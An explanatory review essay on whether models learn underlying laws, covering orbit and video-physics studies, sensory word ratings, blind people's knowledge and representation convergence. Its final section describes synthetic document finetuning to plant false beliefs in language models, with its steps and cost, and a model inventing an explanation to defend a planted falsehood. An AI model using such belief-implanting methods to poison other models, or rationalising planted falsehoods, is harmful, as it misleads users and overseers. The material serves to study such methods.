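They trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. On systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it further on a task that is easy for anyone who knows the law, which was to give the force between the sun and a planet:

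$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The test is based on the idea that a learner with the right law needs only a few examples, because it can calculate the rest from the law. The researchers gave the model 1% of the true forces for our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

In a larger version, the researchers trained the model on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none resembling the law of gravity. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ and did not depend on distance. When the researchers gave a learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law.

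Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. After further training to write out the whole board, models often gave some discs the wrong colour, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the correct one. They conclude that the models recover enough of the board to predict legal moves. This is compatible with the earlier probe, which found nearly all of the board in Othello-GPT's activity, because a model need not use everything a probe can read.

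### Why the orbit model missed the law

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the orbit model received its data. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, each a separate token. At the start of training, neighbouring bins were no more related to the model than distant ones. The model learned only roughly which bins were close together, and without accurate distances it could not have computed gravity. Adding data helped less and less. Using fewer bins helped far more, as did giving the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

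With ordinary numbers, small errors built up until a predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. The researchers fixed this by adding noise to past positions during training, so the model learned to correct for imperfect inputs. The model then made good predictions but still hadn't learned the law.

The last change was to how much of the past the model could see. Newton's law needs only the current position and the one before it. Over a short time step $\Delta t$,

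$$\vec r_{t+1}\approx 2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}-GM\,\frac{\vec r_t}{\|\vec r_t\|^3}(\Delta t)^2 .$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards a sun of mass $M$. Someone who can see a hundred past positions could instead fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve.

Liu and colleagues trained models with different amounts of context and used probes to look for both solutions. In a model given 100 positions, the probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998 (1 would be perfect) and the force with about 0.9. In a model given only two positions, they recovered the force with an $R^2$ of 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. The same kind of network therefore learned something like Kepler's solution or something like Newton's, depending on how many positions it was given.

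The models with longer contexts also made better predictions, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training that rewards only accurate prediction would therefore favour the ellipse. An ellipse correctly describes these orbits, so the model had learned more than how they look, but the description would fail if a second star passed by.

The evidence for Newton's solution is more limited than the evidence against it. It comes only from probes, whereas Vafa and colleagues gave their model a new task. The researchers also chose a context of two because they already knew the form of Newton's law. Their knowledge of physics therefore restricted the solutions the network could learn, although it learned the force without being given it.

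### Balls and squares at the edge of the data

Video seems more promising than text for learning physics, because a camera records falling objects whether or not anyone thinks them worth describing. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video generators from scratch on simulated balls that rolled at a constant speed, collided or fell in an arc. These generators were diffusion models, which produce a video by gradually removing noise. Each received the first three frames of a video, enough to work out a ball's speed, and had to produce the rest.

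For a ball rolling steadily at a speed within the training range, the largest model in this comparison, trained on 3 million videos, had an average speed error of 0.012. This was nearly perfect, since measuring speeds from the true videos gave an error of 0.010. When the ball's speed or size was outside the training range, the error rose to 0.427, about 35 times as much. Increasing the data a hundredfold and the model from 22 million to 310 million parameters did not reduce this error.

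More training data did help with new combinations of familiar objects. In another experiment, each video contained four of eight kinds of object, and the researchers kept 10 of the 70 possible combinations for testing. As the training data grew from 600,000 to 6 million videos, the share of physically implausible results on the new combinations fell from 67% to 10%.

Kang and colleagues argue that the models fail because they copy the nearest training example instead of applying a general rule. They trained one on fast balls moving in both directions, then showed it a slow ball. The ball sometimes reversed direction after the opening frames, as if the model had switched to a fast example going the other way.

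They also tested which features determine the training example that a model treats as nearest. If all the balls in training were red and all the squares blue, a model shown a red square might turn it into a ball, because colour outweighed shape. Across such pairs of features, the models gave most weight to colour, followed by size, velocity and shape. Colour is the only one of these features that has no effect on motion in the simulated world.

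People extrapolate less easily to situations they have never seen than Kang and colleagues say. In a 1980 experiment, the psychologist Michael McCloskey and his colleagues asked university students to draw the path of a ball as it leaves a curved tube. Many drew it continuing to curve, though it actually goes straight. Failing to extrapolate shows that a model lacks the law, but many people also manage in daily life without it.

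### Scoring physics apart from looks

Simulated balls look nothing like the videos that commercial generators learn from, so for *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 small experiments with real objects. In one, a rubber duck in the middle of a row of falling dominoes interrupts the chain. The researchers filmed each experiment twice, from three angles each time, which gave 396 eight-second videos. A generator gets either the first three seconds of a video or only the last frame of those three seconds, usually with a written description of the scene, and has to produce the next five seconds.

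This test, called Physics-IQ, compares the generated video with the real one by asking where things move, when they move, how much they move, and how close the pixels are. For the first of these it marks every part of the picture in which something moved, then divides the area that the two videos share by the total area that either covers:

$$\text{Spatial IoU}=\frac{|M_{\text{real}}\cap M_{\text{gen}}|}{|M_{\text{real}}\cup M_{\text{gen}}|}$$

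If the real movement covers 100 small squares, the generated movement covers 80, and they share 45, the score is $45/135$, or one third. Two real takes of the same experiment also differ, scoring 0.678 on average. The final score combines all four measures and is scaled so that a second real take would get 100.

The researchers measured realism separately. They showed a real and a generated video of the same scene to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, and asked it which was generated. Accuracy near 50% means Gemini could hardly tell them apart. The table gives the results for four of the eight systems tested.

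| Generator | Physics-IQ score | How often Gemini spotted the generated video |
|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet, given several frames | 29.5 | 77.3% |
| Lumiere, given several frames | 23.0 | 86.9% |
| Runway Gen 3 | 22.8 | 74.8% |
| Sora | 10.0 | 55.6% |

Motamed and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between how realistic the eight systems' videos looked and how well they scored on physics. OpenAI's Sora produced the most realistic videos but had the lowest physics score. In one clip from Runway Gen 3, a burning match goes down into a glass of water, and as the flame touches the surface a candle appears and catches fire. The sequence is impossible, even though each frame looks fine. Lumiere turned a red pool table green as soon as it began to generate, presumably because most pool tables in its training videos were green.

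Eight systems are too few to show that realism and physics are unrelated in general. Sora also lost points because it often cut to another camera angle, which the test penalises heavily even though a cut breaks no law of nature. The realism scores came from Gemini rather than a panel of people. Still, the Sora result refutes the inference that a video generator that makes convincing pictures must have learned how things move.

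### Surprise at impossible events

A generator has to draw every leaf and shadow, and could fail a test of physics because it draws badly. Meta's V-JEPA avoids this by predicting a learned summary of the missing part of a video, in the form of vectors, and never producing a picture. Researchers test it with a method from the study of infants, who tend to look longer at events that seem to surprise them. A ball rolls behind a screen, for example, and when the screen comes down the ball has vanished. If $\hat z_t$ is the summary the model predicted for a moment $t$ and $z_t$ is the summary of what the video then showed, its surprise is the distance between them:

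$$S_t=\|\hat z_t-z_t\|$$

The model passes if its surprise score is higher for the impossible video than for a matching possible one. The videos need to match because, as with sentence probability, a rare but possible event can also produce a high score.

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) reports that V-JEPA passes such tests on both synthetic and real videos without any training for the task or any labels marking events as possible or impossible. The paper concludes that a learner does not need the built-in knowledge of objects that some psychologists think infants have, but adds that the model is not accurate under all conditions. The result concerns basic expectations, such as that objects continue to exist, and a system could have all of these without knowing how fast a ball falls.

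The original IntPhys test used very simple scenes. *IntPhys 2* (2025) replaces them with photorealistic ones that have complex lighting, shadows, objects that hide each other and, in some videos, a moving camera. The camera movement makes it harder to pass the test by reacting to crude changes in the picture, because nearly everything changes when the camera moves.

IntPhys 2 renders its impossible events in Unreal Engine, software for making video games, because such events can't be filmed. A vanishing ball breaks the laws of nature but is ordinary in a game. A model trained on many hours of recorded games might reasonably treat it as less surprising, and the test would count this as a failure to understand physics.

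### Video generators in 2026

The Physics-IQ scores from early 2025 are now out of date, and the test has changed. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) audited it with advice from two of its original authors. Of the 198 videos used for scoring, 69 had an unclear or wrong description. One described a ball rolling out of a pipe towards a rubber duck without indicating the ball's speed, so neither a person nor a model could predict what would happen next. In 59 videos, movements unrelated to the experiment affected the score. The researchers corrected both problems and changed the scoring formula so that every video counts equally.

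They then tested six newer generators. Wan 2.2 came first under the old method, but under the new one Grok Imagine Video and HunyuanVideo 1.5 overtook it, Cosmos 3 came fourth, Sora 2 fifth and P-Video last. Most scores rose, largely because the descriptions were better, so the rise is not good evidence of progress since 2025. Sora 2 also did notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025, so a score for a commercial service applies only to the date of the test.

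The audit casts more doubt on small differences between generators than on the claim that a video can look realistic and still break the laws of physics. *Physically Viable World Models* (2026) still supports that claim. In one test, researchers gave a diffusion model a picture of a ball on a ramp and told it that the ball would roll down, knock over a cup and spill the water. The video did not come close to the true motion, and the paper concludes that even the best such models cannot reliably replace a simple physics simulator. This is a demonstration, not a score over many cases, but the model failed even though its instructions described the outcome.

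Prompts can also make a model look better than it is. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that when a generated apple falls, it is unclear whether the model has learned how apples behave or has only followed a prompt that said the apple falls. For this reason, the revised Physics-IQ descriptions give the set-up and what starts the action, but not what happens next.

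Video generators may also encode more physics than their videos show. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) runs diffusion models in reverse on real videos and applies probes to their internal activity. The probes could recover physical quantities and whether an event was physically plausible, even though the same kind of model produces videos that break physical laws. If this holds up, some of the failures occur when the model turns this information into pictures, and better generation methods could fix them without the model learning more physics.

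### Whether more data would be enough

Motamed and colleagues argue that training on more videos should improve a model's grasp of physics, because a better grasp should help it predict the next frame, much as language models learned grammar by predicting text. The fall from 67% to 10% in implausible combinations supports this argument, and so do V-JEPA's results. Optimists about scale can also fairly object that the results on balls, orbits and taxi routes come from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, trained on very narrow data.

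The opposing argument is that a model can predict well without learning the true law. Vafa and colleagues' orbit model predicted almost perfectly after training on 20 billion tokens but had not learned a usable law of gravity, and Liu and colleagues got better predictions from models that represented the force less exactly. Kang and colleagues found no improvement outside the training range at any model size they tried. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* cites further work from 2026 with the same result. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (September 2026) describes video generators as having basic physical common sense but not being guaranteed to obey physical laws.

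Both sides could be right. As the training data grows to cover more scenes, a model that copies the nearest example will make fewer visible mistakes, even if it never learns a law. That would be good enough for most films, but an engineer who wants to know how a new kind of bridge behaves in a storm would still need a model that knows the law, because nobody has filmed that case. On present evidence, scale alone seems unlikely to teach a model the law, whereas changing what the model sees or has to predict has made a large difference in several of these small worlds.

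One such change would be to let the model act. In all of these experiments the learner only received recordings. A child who wonders whether the red ball rolls further because it is red can roll the blue one. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, treats as an open question whether watching videos can ever be enough or a system has to intervene in the world. The title of an opinion paper, *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), suggests that watching may not be enough. Kang and colleagues' simulator would be well suited to testing this. One model could choose which balls to launch, and how fast, while another watched the same number of videos chosen at random. If both kept within the same range of speeds and the model that chose had a lower error outside that range, that would be evidence that acting teaches something about the law that watching does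 not.

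## Comparisons of learners with and without sight or touch

If seeing and moving teach something that other people's words do not, learners that can see and move should differ from learners that cannot. Researchers test this by comparing models with people, text-only models with models that also learned from images, or sighted people with people born blind.

### Ratings of 4,442 words

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models rate words on scales that psychologists had already given to people. The human ratings came from two collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants, that have 4,442 English words in common. Seven of the 18 scales measure properties that are not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how exciting a word is and how easy its meaning is to picture. Six others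 measure how much people experience what the word refers to through a given sense, and five measure how much they experience it by moving a given part of the body, such as the legs or torso.

The main measure was a rank correlation, which is 1 when the model and the people put the words in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. If people think roses smell more than soap, and soap more than bricks, a model with the same order scores 1 even if all its numbers are too high.

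People also disagree with each other, so the researchers measured how well each model agreed with individual people and how well those people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of scales on which each model's agreement was not detectably lower than the people's.

| Kind of scale | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No particular sense or movement (7 scales) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
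| Senses (6 scales) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement (5 scales) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated how good or bad words' meanings are, and their ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.90 and 0.93, respectively. GPT-4's correlation was 0.66 for ratings of experience through the hands and arms.

A second measure combined the scales of each kind and tested whether the models place the same words close together as people do. For example, pasta and roses both smell strongly, but pasta is more like noodles overall. OpenAI's two models matched people slightly less well on the senses than on the first group of scales, and much less well on movement. Google's two models did much worse on both the senses and movement, with no clear difference between those two kinds of scale. The decline from abstract to sensory to movement-related features therefore fairly describes the averages,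 but not every model. The researchers found no good evidence that models did worse on concrete words overall, so the decline depends on the feature and not on the word.

Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why movement is hardest. People may seldom describe their movements, or concepts of movement may depend more on having a body. More text about movement would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the second.

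When the researchers asked how much "you" experience something, the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked about "human beings" instead. The scores therefore measure how well a model can report on human experience, which it could learn about from text. For example, it could learn that people smell flowers from a florist's catalogue.

A rating question also names the feature it asks about. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) avoided this hint by having 21 models list properties of abstract concepts in their own words, as people had done in earlier experiments. It reports a large and consistent gap between the models' answers and people's. But it also found internal features related to the senses, bodily states and social life in Google's Gemma models. Models may therefore hold information about human experience but leave it out of their answers unless a question mentions it.

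### Pitch, colour and taste from text

Text still contains much sensory structure. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou and colleagues found part of the structure of perceived colour in text-only models. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues extended the question to sounds and tastes. They gave GPT models descriptions of two stimuli, such as the codes for two colours, and asked how similar people would find them on a scale from 0 to 1. Each prompt included three examples with human ratings. They averaged ten answers per pair and compared the averages with human data.

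| Stimuli | Best model's correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 0.89 |
| Colour | 0.89 |
| Spoken consonants | 0.57 |
| Taste | 0.54 |
| Timbre of instruments | 0.42 |

The model's score for consonants was low because the human participants' ratings were inconsistent. When the researchers split the participants into two halves, the halves' ratings correlated at only 0.46, so the model's agreement with people was about as high as it could be with these data.

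People generally hear notes as less alike the further apart they are, but they hear two notes an octave apart, one with twice the frequency of the other, as unusually similar. The models' similarity ratings also rose at the octave. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its ratings, it mentioned octaves and frequency ratios, which any introduction to music theory covers. A model can also calculate part of the similarity between two colours from their red-green-blue codes. The high scores show that text and numbers can contain this information, but not that the model learned it as a listener or viewer would.

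A test of colour names gives clearer evidence of borrowing. The researchers asked people and models to name 330 colours in English or Russian. Russian has separate everyday words for darker blue (*siniy*) and lighter blue (*goluboy*). GPT-4 used both words. It divided the same colour codes differently depending on the language of the question, so it must have learned these boundaries from speakers.

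### What images add

Two of the models Xu and colleagues tested, GPT-4 and Gemini, had learned from images as well as text, according to the information available to the researchers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone. The researchers calculated how much more closely GPT-4 matched people than GPT-3.5 did on each of the 18 scales, and did the same for Gemini and PaLM. The gains were larger on scales more closely related to sight, and this relation accounted for about 70% of the variation in gains between the OpenAI models and 26% between the Google models. The match with people also improved on touch, perhaps because how a thing looks often reveals how it feels.

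*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives some of the individual figures. The correlation for sight rose from 0.27 with GPT-3.5 to 0.76 with GPT-4. Part of the pattern could arise because GPT-3.5 had much more room to improve on sight than on good and bad, where its correlation was already about 0.90. But it also had room to improve on the scale for feet and legs, where the correlation rose only from 0.38 to 0.58.

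The larger difficulty is that GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides being trained on images. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage over the average of the other models was about 0.15 for colour, and almost the same for pitch, taste and consonants. They attribute the improvement to better training on text, because images should have helped most with colour. One study was about how much people use their eyes and the other was about which colours look alike, so both findings could be correct for their own task.

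Two further results weaken the case for images. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a newer, text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), GPT-4 came closer to people's ratings than GPT-4o, a later model built to handle images and sound. But no model tested there matched people's ratings as closely as people matched each other's.

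A better experiment would train two copies of one model on the same text, then give one copy photographs and the other written descriptions of the same scenes. Any difference between the copies would be much easier to attribute to the images. The experiment would still not measure the effect of seeing the world as it is, because people choose what to photograph, which pictures to put online, and what to mention in captions.

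### Pictures and captions

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality, so the kind of data may matter less as models improve. A photograph of a harbour and a sentence about it both depend on the same harbour, so a good model of either kind of data should come to reflect what harbours are like. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on the wall of a cave, as the networks see only their training data.

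"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) argues that models that can do a hundred tasks should resemble each other more than models that can do only one, because fewer internal arrangements work for all hundred. It also cites Sharma and colleagues (2024), who had models trained only on language, without any images, write programs that draw pictures. The pictures were good enough to train a decent vision system.

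To measure convergence, Huh and colleagues used pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. An image model turns each picture into a vector, and a language model does the same with each caption. For picture $i$, let $N_k^{\text{image}}(i)$ be the $k$ pictures whose vectors are most similar to its own, and let $N_k^{\text{text}}(i)$ be the corresponding set for its caption. The score is the share of neighbours that the two sets have in common, averaged over all the pairs:

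$$s_i=\frac{|N_k^{\text{image}}(i)\cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

If each set has ten neighbours and two are in both, the score is 0.2. Huh and colleagues found that language models that predicted text better generally agreed more with image models.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the measurement on much larger collections. With the original 1,024 pairs, one image model and one language model scored 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. In a collection that small, two models may pick the same picture because it shows the only other car. When the researchers searched among 15 million pairs, the score fell to 0.008. With more cars to choose from, an image model might select one photographed from the same angle, while a language model might select a caption that names the same make, so their choices no longer match even though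 both are sensible.

Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between models trained on the same kind of data stayed stable as the collection grew. This is evidence against the objection that a larger collection is simply a harder test. Agreement between text and images also persisted when the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours instead of the nearest ten items. Text and image models therefore share broad categories, such as cars and birds, but arrange the members of a category differently. More recent language models did not continue the rise in agreement that Huh and colleagues had observed, and richer captions did not remove the difference.

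Other critics have questioned the measures themselves. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes a study by Gröger and colleagues in which several measures of overall similarity stopped rising with model size once the researchers corrected for chance similarity. Agreement about nearest neighbours still rose, but *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that this measure records only which items are neighbours, not how far apart they are. Koepke and colleagues think the remaining agreement is mostly the same coarse overlap they found, because ten neighbours out of about a thousand cover a fairly broad category.

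*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers disagree about what the models would be converging to, and that the similarity of two models depends partly on the data used to compare them. Wikipedia's editors chose the pictures and wrote the captions, so some of the similarity may reflect what people find worth showing and describing.

Even complete convergence between image and language models would not show which of the things they represent are real. An image model can group paintings of mermaids together, and a language model can group sentences about mermaids together, so the two could represent mermaids in the same way even though mermaids do not exist.

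### What people born blind know about animals

The philosopher John Locke thought no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults to sort cards with the names of 30 animals by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The blind participants' cards were in Braille.

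The researchers asked whether blind people learn what animals look like by remembering descriptions, such as "elephants are grey", or by inferring it from other things they know. If they mostly remember descriptions, they should agree most with sighted people about the features that are easiest to describe. The table compares the two groups' sorting and gives an index of how easily sighted people put each feature into words.

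| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | How easily sighted people described it |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Colour was the easiest feature to describe, but the groups agreed on it least, which is the opposite of what the first explanation predicts. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mainly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has feathers and wings, but not that its breast is red.

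The blind participants' mistakes support this conclusion. In another task, 30% of them said that elephants have fur and 50% said that hippos do. Sighted people are unlikely to have told them this, but it is a reasonable inference from the fact that both animals are mammals. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird, while most sighted participants chose the parrot. Inference could also be more accurate than sight. Sharks have scales too fine to see easily, and 55% of blind participants said that sharks have scales, while 75% of sighted participants said they have skin.

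These people had learned from others that sharks are fish and that fish have scales, but they may have reached the conclusion about sharks themselves. Secondhand knowledge can therefore lead to independent judgements. A mistake that nobody taught can be better evidence of independent reasoning than a correct answer found in encyclopedias, so such mistakes are worth looking for in language models too.

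Kim and colleagues could not fully exclude Locke's own explanation, which is that blind people know shapes by touch, so a description of a round object connects with something they have felt, whereas the word "white" connects with no such experience. If Locke is right, the blind participants' success with shape depended on touch, which a text-only model lacks. Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, cautions against treating blind people and language models as comparable. Blindness removes one sense, so what blind people know is evidence about whether sight is necessary, not about a learner with no senses.

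*Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* gives some evidence that touch matters. When participants acted out concepts silently, blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too large or distant to handle, but equally often for objects they could handle. The two groups shared a lot of knowledge and differed mainly in the details.

### Why a fairy tale book has many colours

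In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, and in each pair colour mattered more to one object's function than to the other's.

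Sighted people, blind people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to objects like the fairy tale book. Individual sighted people's answers correlated at 0.72 on average with those of a separate sighted group, and blind people's at 0.59. GPT-4's answers correlated with individual people's at about 0.50. Its largest error was giving scrapbooking tape far more colours than people did.

The explanations also differed. One blind participant said that an instruction manual would need a single colour so that people could find it among other booklets. GPT-4's explanation began, "Most I've seen usually have a base color". The blind participant reasoned from the manual's purpose, while GPT-4 worded its answer like a sighted person remembering manuals. A model's explanation may not show how it reached its answer, so GPT-4 may have used the manual's purpose too. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether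 GPT-4 has anything like a person's understanding of why objects look as they do.

GPT-4 also gives correct colours for many things whose colours blind people often don't know. It identifies axolotls as pink, whereas in earlier work by Kim and colleagues only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow. A system trained on far more text than any person has read can use stated facts where a blind person has to reason. This makes it harder to find out whether the system can also reason about appearance, unless researchers ask about objects that nobody has described.

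Researchers also disagree about what GPT-4 was trained on. Hauptman and colleagues describe their version as trained exclusively on text, but Xu and colleagues count GPT-4 among the models trained with images. If some of its knowledge came from images, its answers about colourful objects are weaker evidence of what can be learned from text alone.

### From evidence to word inside a model

Comparisons between different learners cannot easily show which difference caused a result. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) avoids this problem by changing the evidence given to one model. The researchers represent the same thing in two separate forms, as part of the surroundings and as an ordinary word. For example, a model might receive evidence of a horse and then have to predict the word "horse" in a sentence. The researchers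 compare cases when the evidence matches the word with cases when it doesn't.

The models learned to use matching evidence through ordinary training, without being told which evidence went with which word. This result is meaningful because the evidence and the word are different symbols to the model, and nothing in their form connects them. The connection was strongest in the middle layers. There, attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier positions to the current one, made information about the surroundings available for predicting the word.

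As with probes, researchers need a causal test to show that the model uses the information they find in a head. Wu and colleagues combined causal analysis with tracing of the model's activity, and concluded that the model connects the word with the evidence by gathering information in this way. They found the same behaviour in dialogues with images and in state-space models, a newer alternative to transformers, but not in an older and simpler recurrent network.

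This experiment is closer to the photograph of the bridge than any of the rating studies, because the model's output depends on evidence about the present situation as well as on what usually follows in text. But in the text version, the surroundings are also symbols that the researchers supply, and in the image version, the model depends on whoever supplied the picture. A picture of a horse makes the word "horse" more likely whether someone photographed the horse in a field or an artist made it on a computer.

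## Experiments that change what the training text says

The most direct test of borrowing is to change what the training text says while the world stays the same, and see whether the model's answers change to match. The example of several thousand articles about a bridge collapse was imaginary, but researchers have run real experiments like it, using text about cakes, golfers and the law of gravity.

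Since people would follow the text to some extent too, the informative part is where a model stops following it, and what stops it.

### Planting a false fact

Rowan Wang and colleagues described the usual method, synthetic document finetuning, in April 2025. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used a version of it to teach 24 false facts, one at a time, to the chat model Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They proceeded as follows:

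1. They described, in several paragraphs, a world in which the false fact is true, with its background and consequences.
2. A language model thought up kinds of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then ideas for documents of each kind, and then wrote the documents. Afterwards it criticised and revised them.
3. The researchers mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and put the same short tag in front of every invented one. Without these precautions, the model tended to bring up the false fact when people asked about other things.
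4. They trained the model to predict this text token by token, as in pretraining.
5. They questioned the model in ordinary conversation.

The training documents treated the false fact as true but did not show a chatbot answering questions about it, so the model had to apply what it learned from the documents when answering questions in a chat. The documents were about 500 tokens long, and generating a full set cost about $80. The model usually began to favor the false fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Whether the documents were consistent with each other and stated the fact clearly mattered much more than whether they looked realistic.

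The false facts differed in how much they clashed with what the model had already learned.

| Kind of false fact | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
| Event before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of the event |
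| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

### How deep the belief goes

A model could learn to repeat "450°F" without using the figure for anything. Slocum and colleagues therefore tested whether the model applied the false fact in other tasks, whether it stood by the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the fact resembled its activity for true ones. They compared finetuning with two other methods. One put the false fact in the model's instructions, using the most effective of 20 persuasive versions. The other made targeted changes to the parameters that store a particular fact.

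For the first test, the researchers asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, discuss safety in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each answer matched the false fact or the true one, and they left out unclear answers. Finetuned and instructed models applied most of the false facts, while the models with edited parameters rarely did. The false law of gravity also affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

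To challenge the false facts, the researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also had a second model argue against the false fact over four turns. Models given the fact through instructions often gave it up, while finetuned models mostly kept it and often tried to persuade the other model that it was wrong. In a separate experiment with six facts and the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, chains of thought of up to about 1,200 tokens did not consistently weaken the belief. In one chain, the model acknowledged that 350°F was common advice and still chose 450°F.

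For the internal test, Slocum and colleagues trained truth probes on general knowledge and applied them to the planted facts. The probes mostly classified the false version as true and the true version as false, except for the most egregious facts. They did the same for the instructed models, even though those models abandoned the fact under pressure. A few paragraphs of instructions can therefore reverse how a truth probe classifies a statement. This suggests that such probes partly track agreement with the text a model is reading. The statements about the bridge in the novel and the bridge in the town would test this.

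A stricter test used a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true facts planted in it. The researchers trained probes to separate planted falsehoods from true statements, and tried each probe on a subject left out of its training. The probes caught most of the false facts, but missed all the false events dated after the training data ended and three of the five dated before it. The successes don't prove that the model disbelieved anything, because one probe had partly relied on how normal a statement seemed, and the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

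### Facts that clash with basic knowledge

Training also instilled belief in egregious facts, which contradict basic knowledge, but less firmly. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when the researchers showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong. For another egregious fact, the model gave answers consistent with it 80% of the time after training on 40,000 different documents, but only 50% of the time when the researchers used 2,000 documents and repeated them for the same amount of training.

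Slocum and colleagues could partly predict which false facts a model would adopt. Before planting the facts, they gave the model multiple-choice questions and recorded how much probability it assigned to the false answers. These probabilities accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between facts on most of their measures. The model's own plausibility ratings predicted the outcome less well. A model's resistance to a false fact thus depends heavily on how firmly earlier training favoured the true answer. Earlier training favours neither answer about whether last night's ferry was cancelled, so the model would hardly resist a false report of a cancellation.

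In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a model to believe any fact placed inside a special tag. Each training example put a false fact in the tag, followed by a document that assumed the fact was true. They then tested the model on tagged false facts it had never seen. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the tag as its source. On simple questions, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B met this standard 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000.

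One of their transcripts closely resembles the case of a model that dismisses the photograph of the bridge. A Llama model received a tag with the false claim that Microsoft was founded in Seattle in 1978. When a user mentioned business records of a Microsoft office in Albuquerque in 1975, the model answered that the office was an early operational location, not the founding site. The records were correct, and the model had invented an explanation instead of correcting the false date.

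The result did not fully carry over to a larger model. Qwen3.6, with 27 billion parameters, acted on the false facts about 90% of the time, but in at most 20% of cases did it act on them without citing the tag. Most of its apparent belief was closer to following instructions. Sutradhar and Roger could raise this rate in smaller models by rewarding them for not mentioning the tag, but they acknowledge that this training may only have taught the models not to mention their source.

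They also checked whether planting a fact damages a model's general ability to tell real things from invented ones. They asked whether 24 real and 24 fictional things were real, and calculated

$$\text{separation}=\bar p_{\text{real}}-\bar p_{\text{fictional}},$$

where each $\bar p$ is the average probability the model gave to "real". A model that gives real things 0.9 on average and fictional ones 0.1 has a separation of 0.8. The fictional things included famous ones, such as Hogwarts, and names made up for the test, such as the Ondari River.

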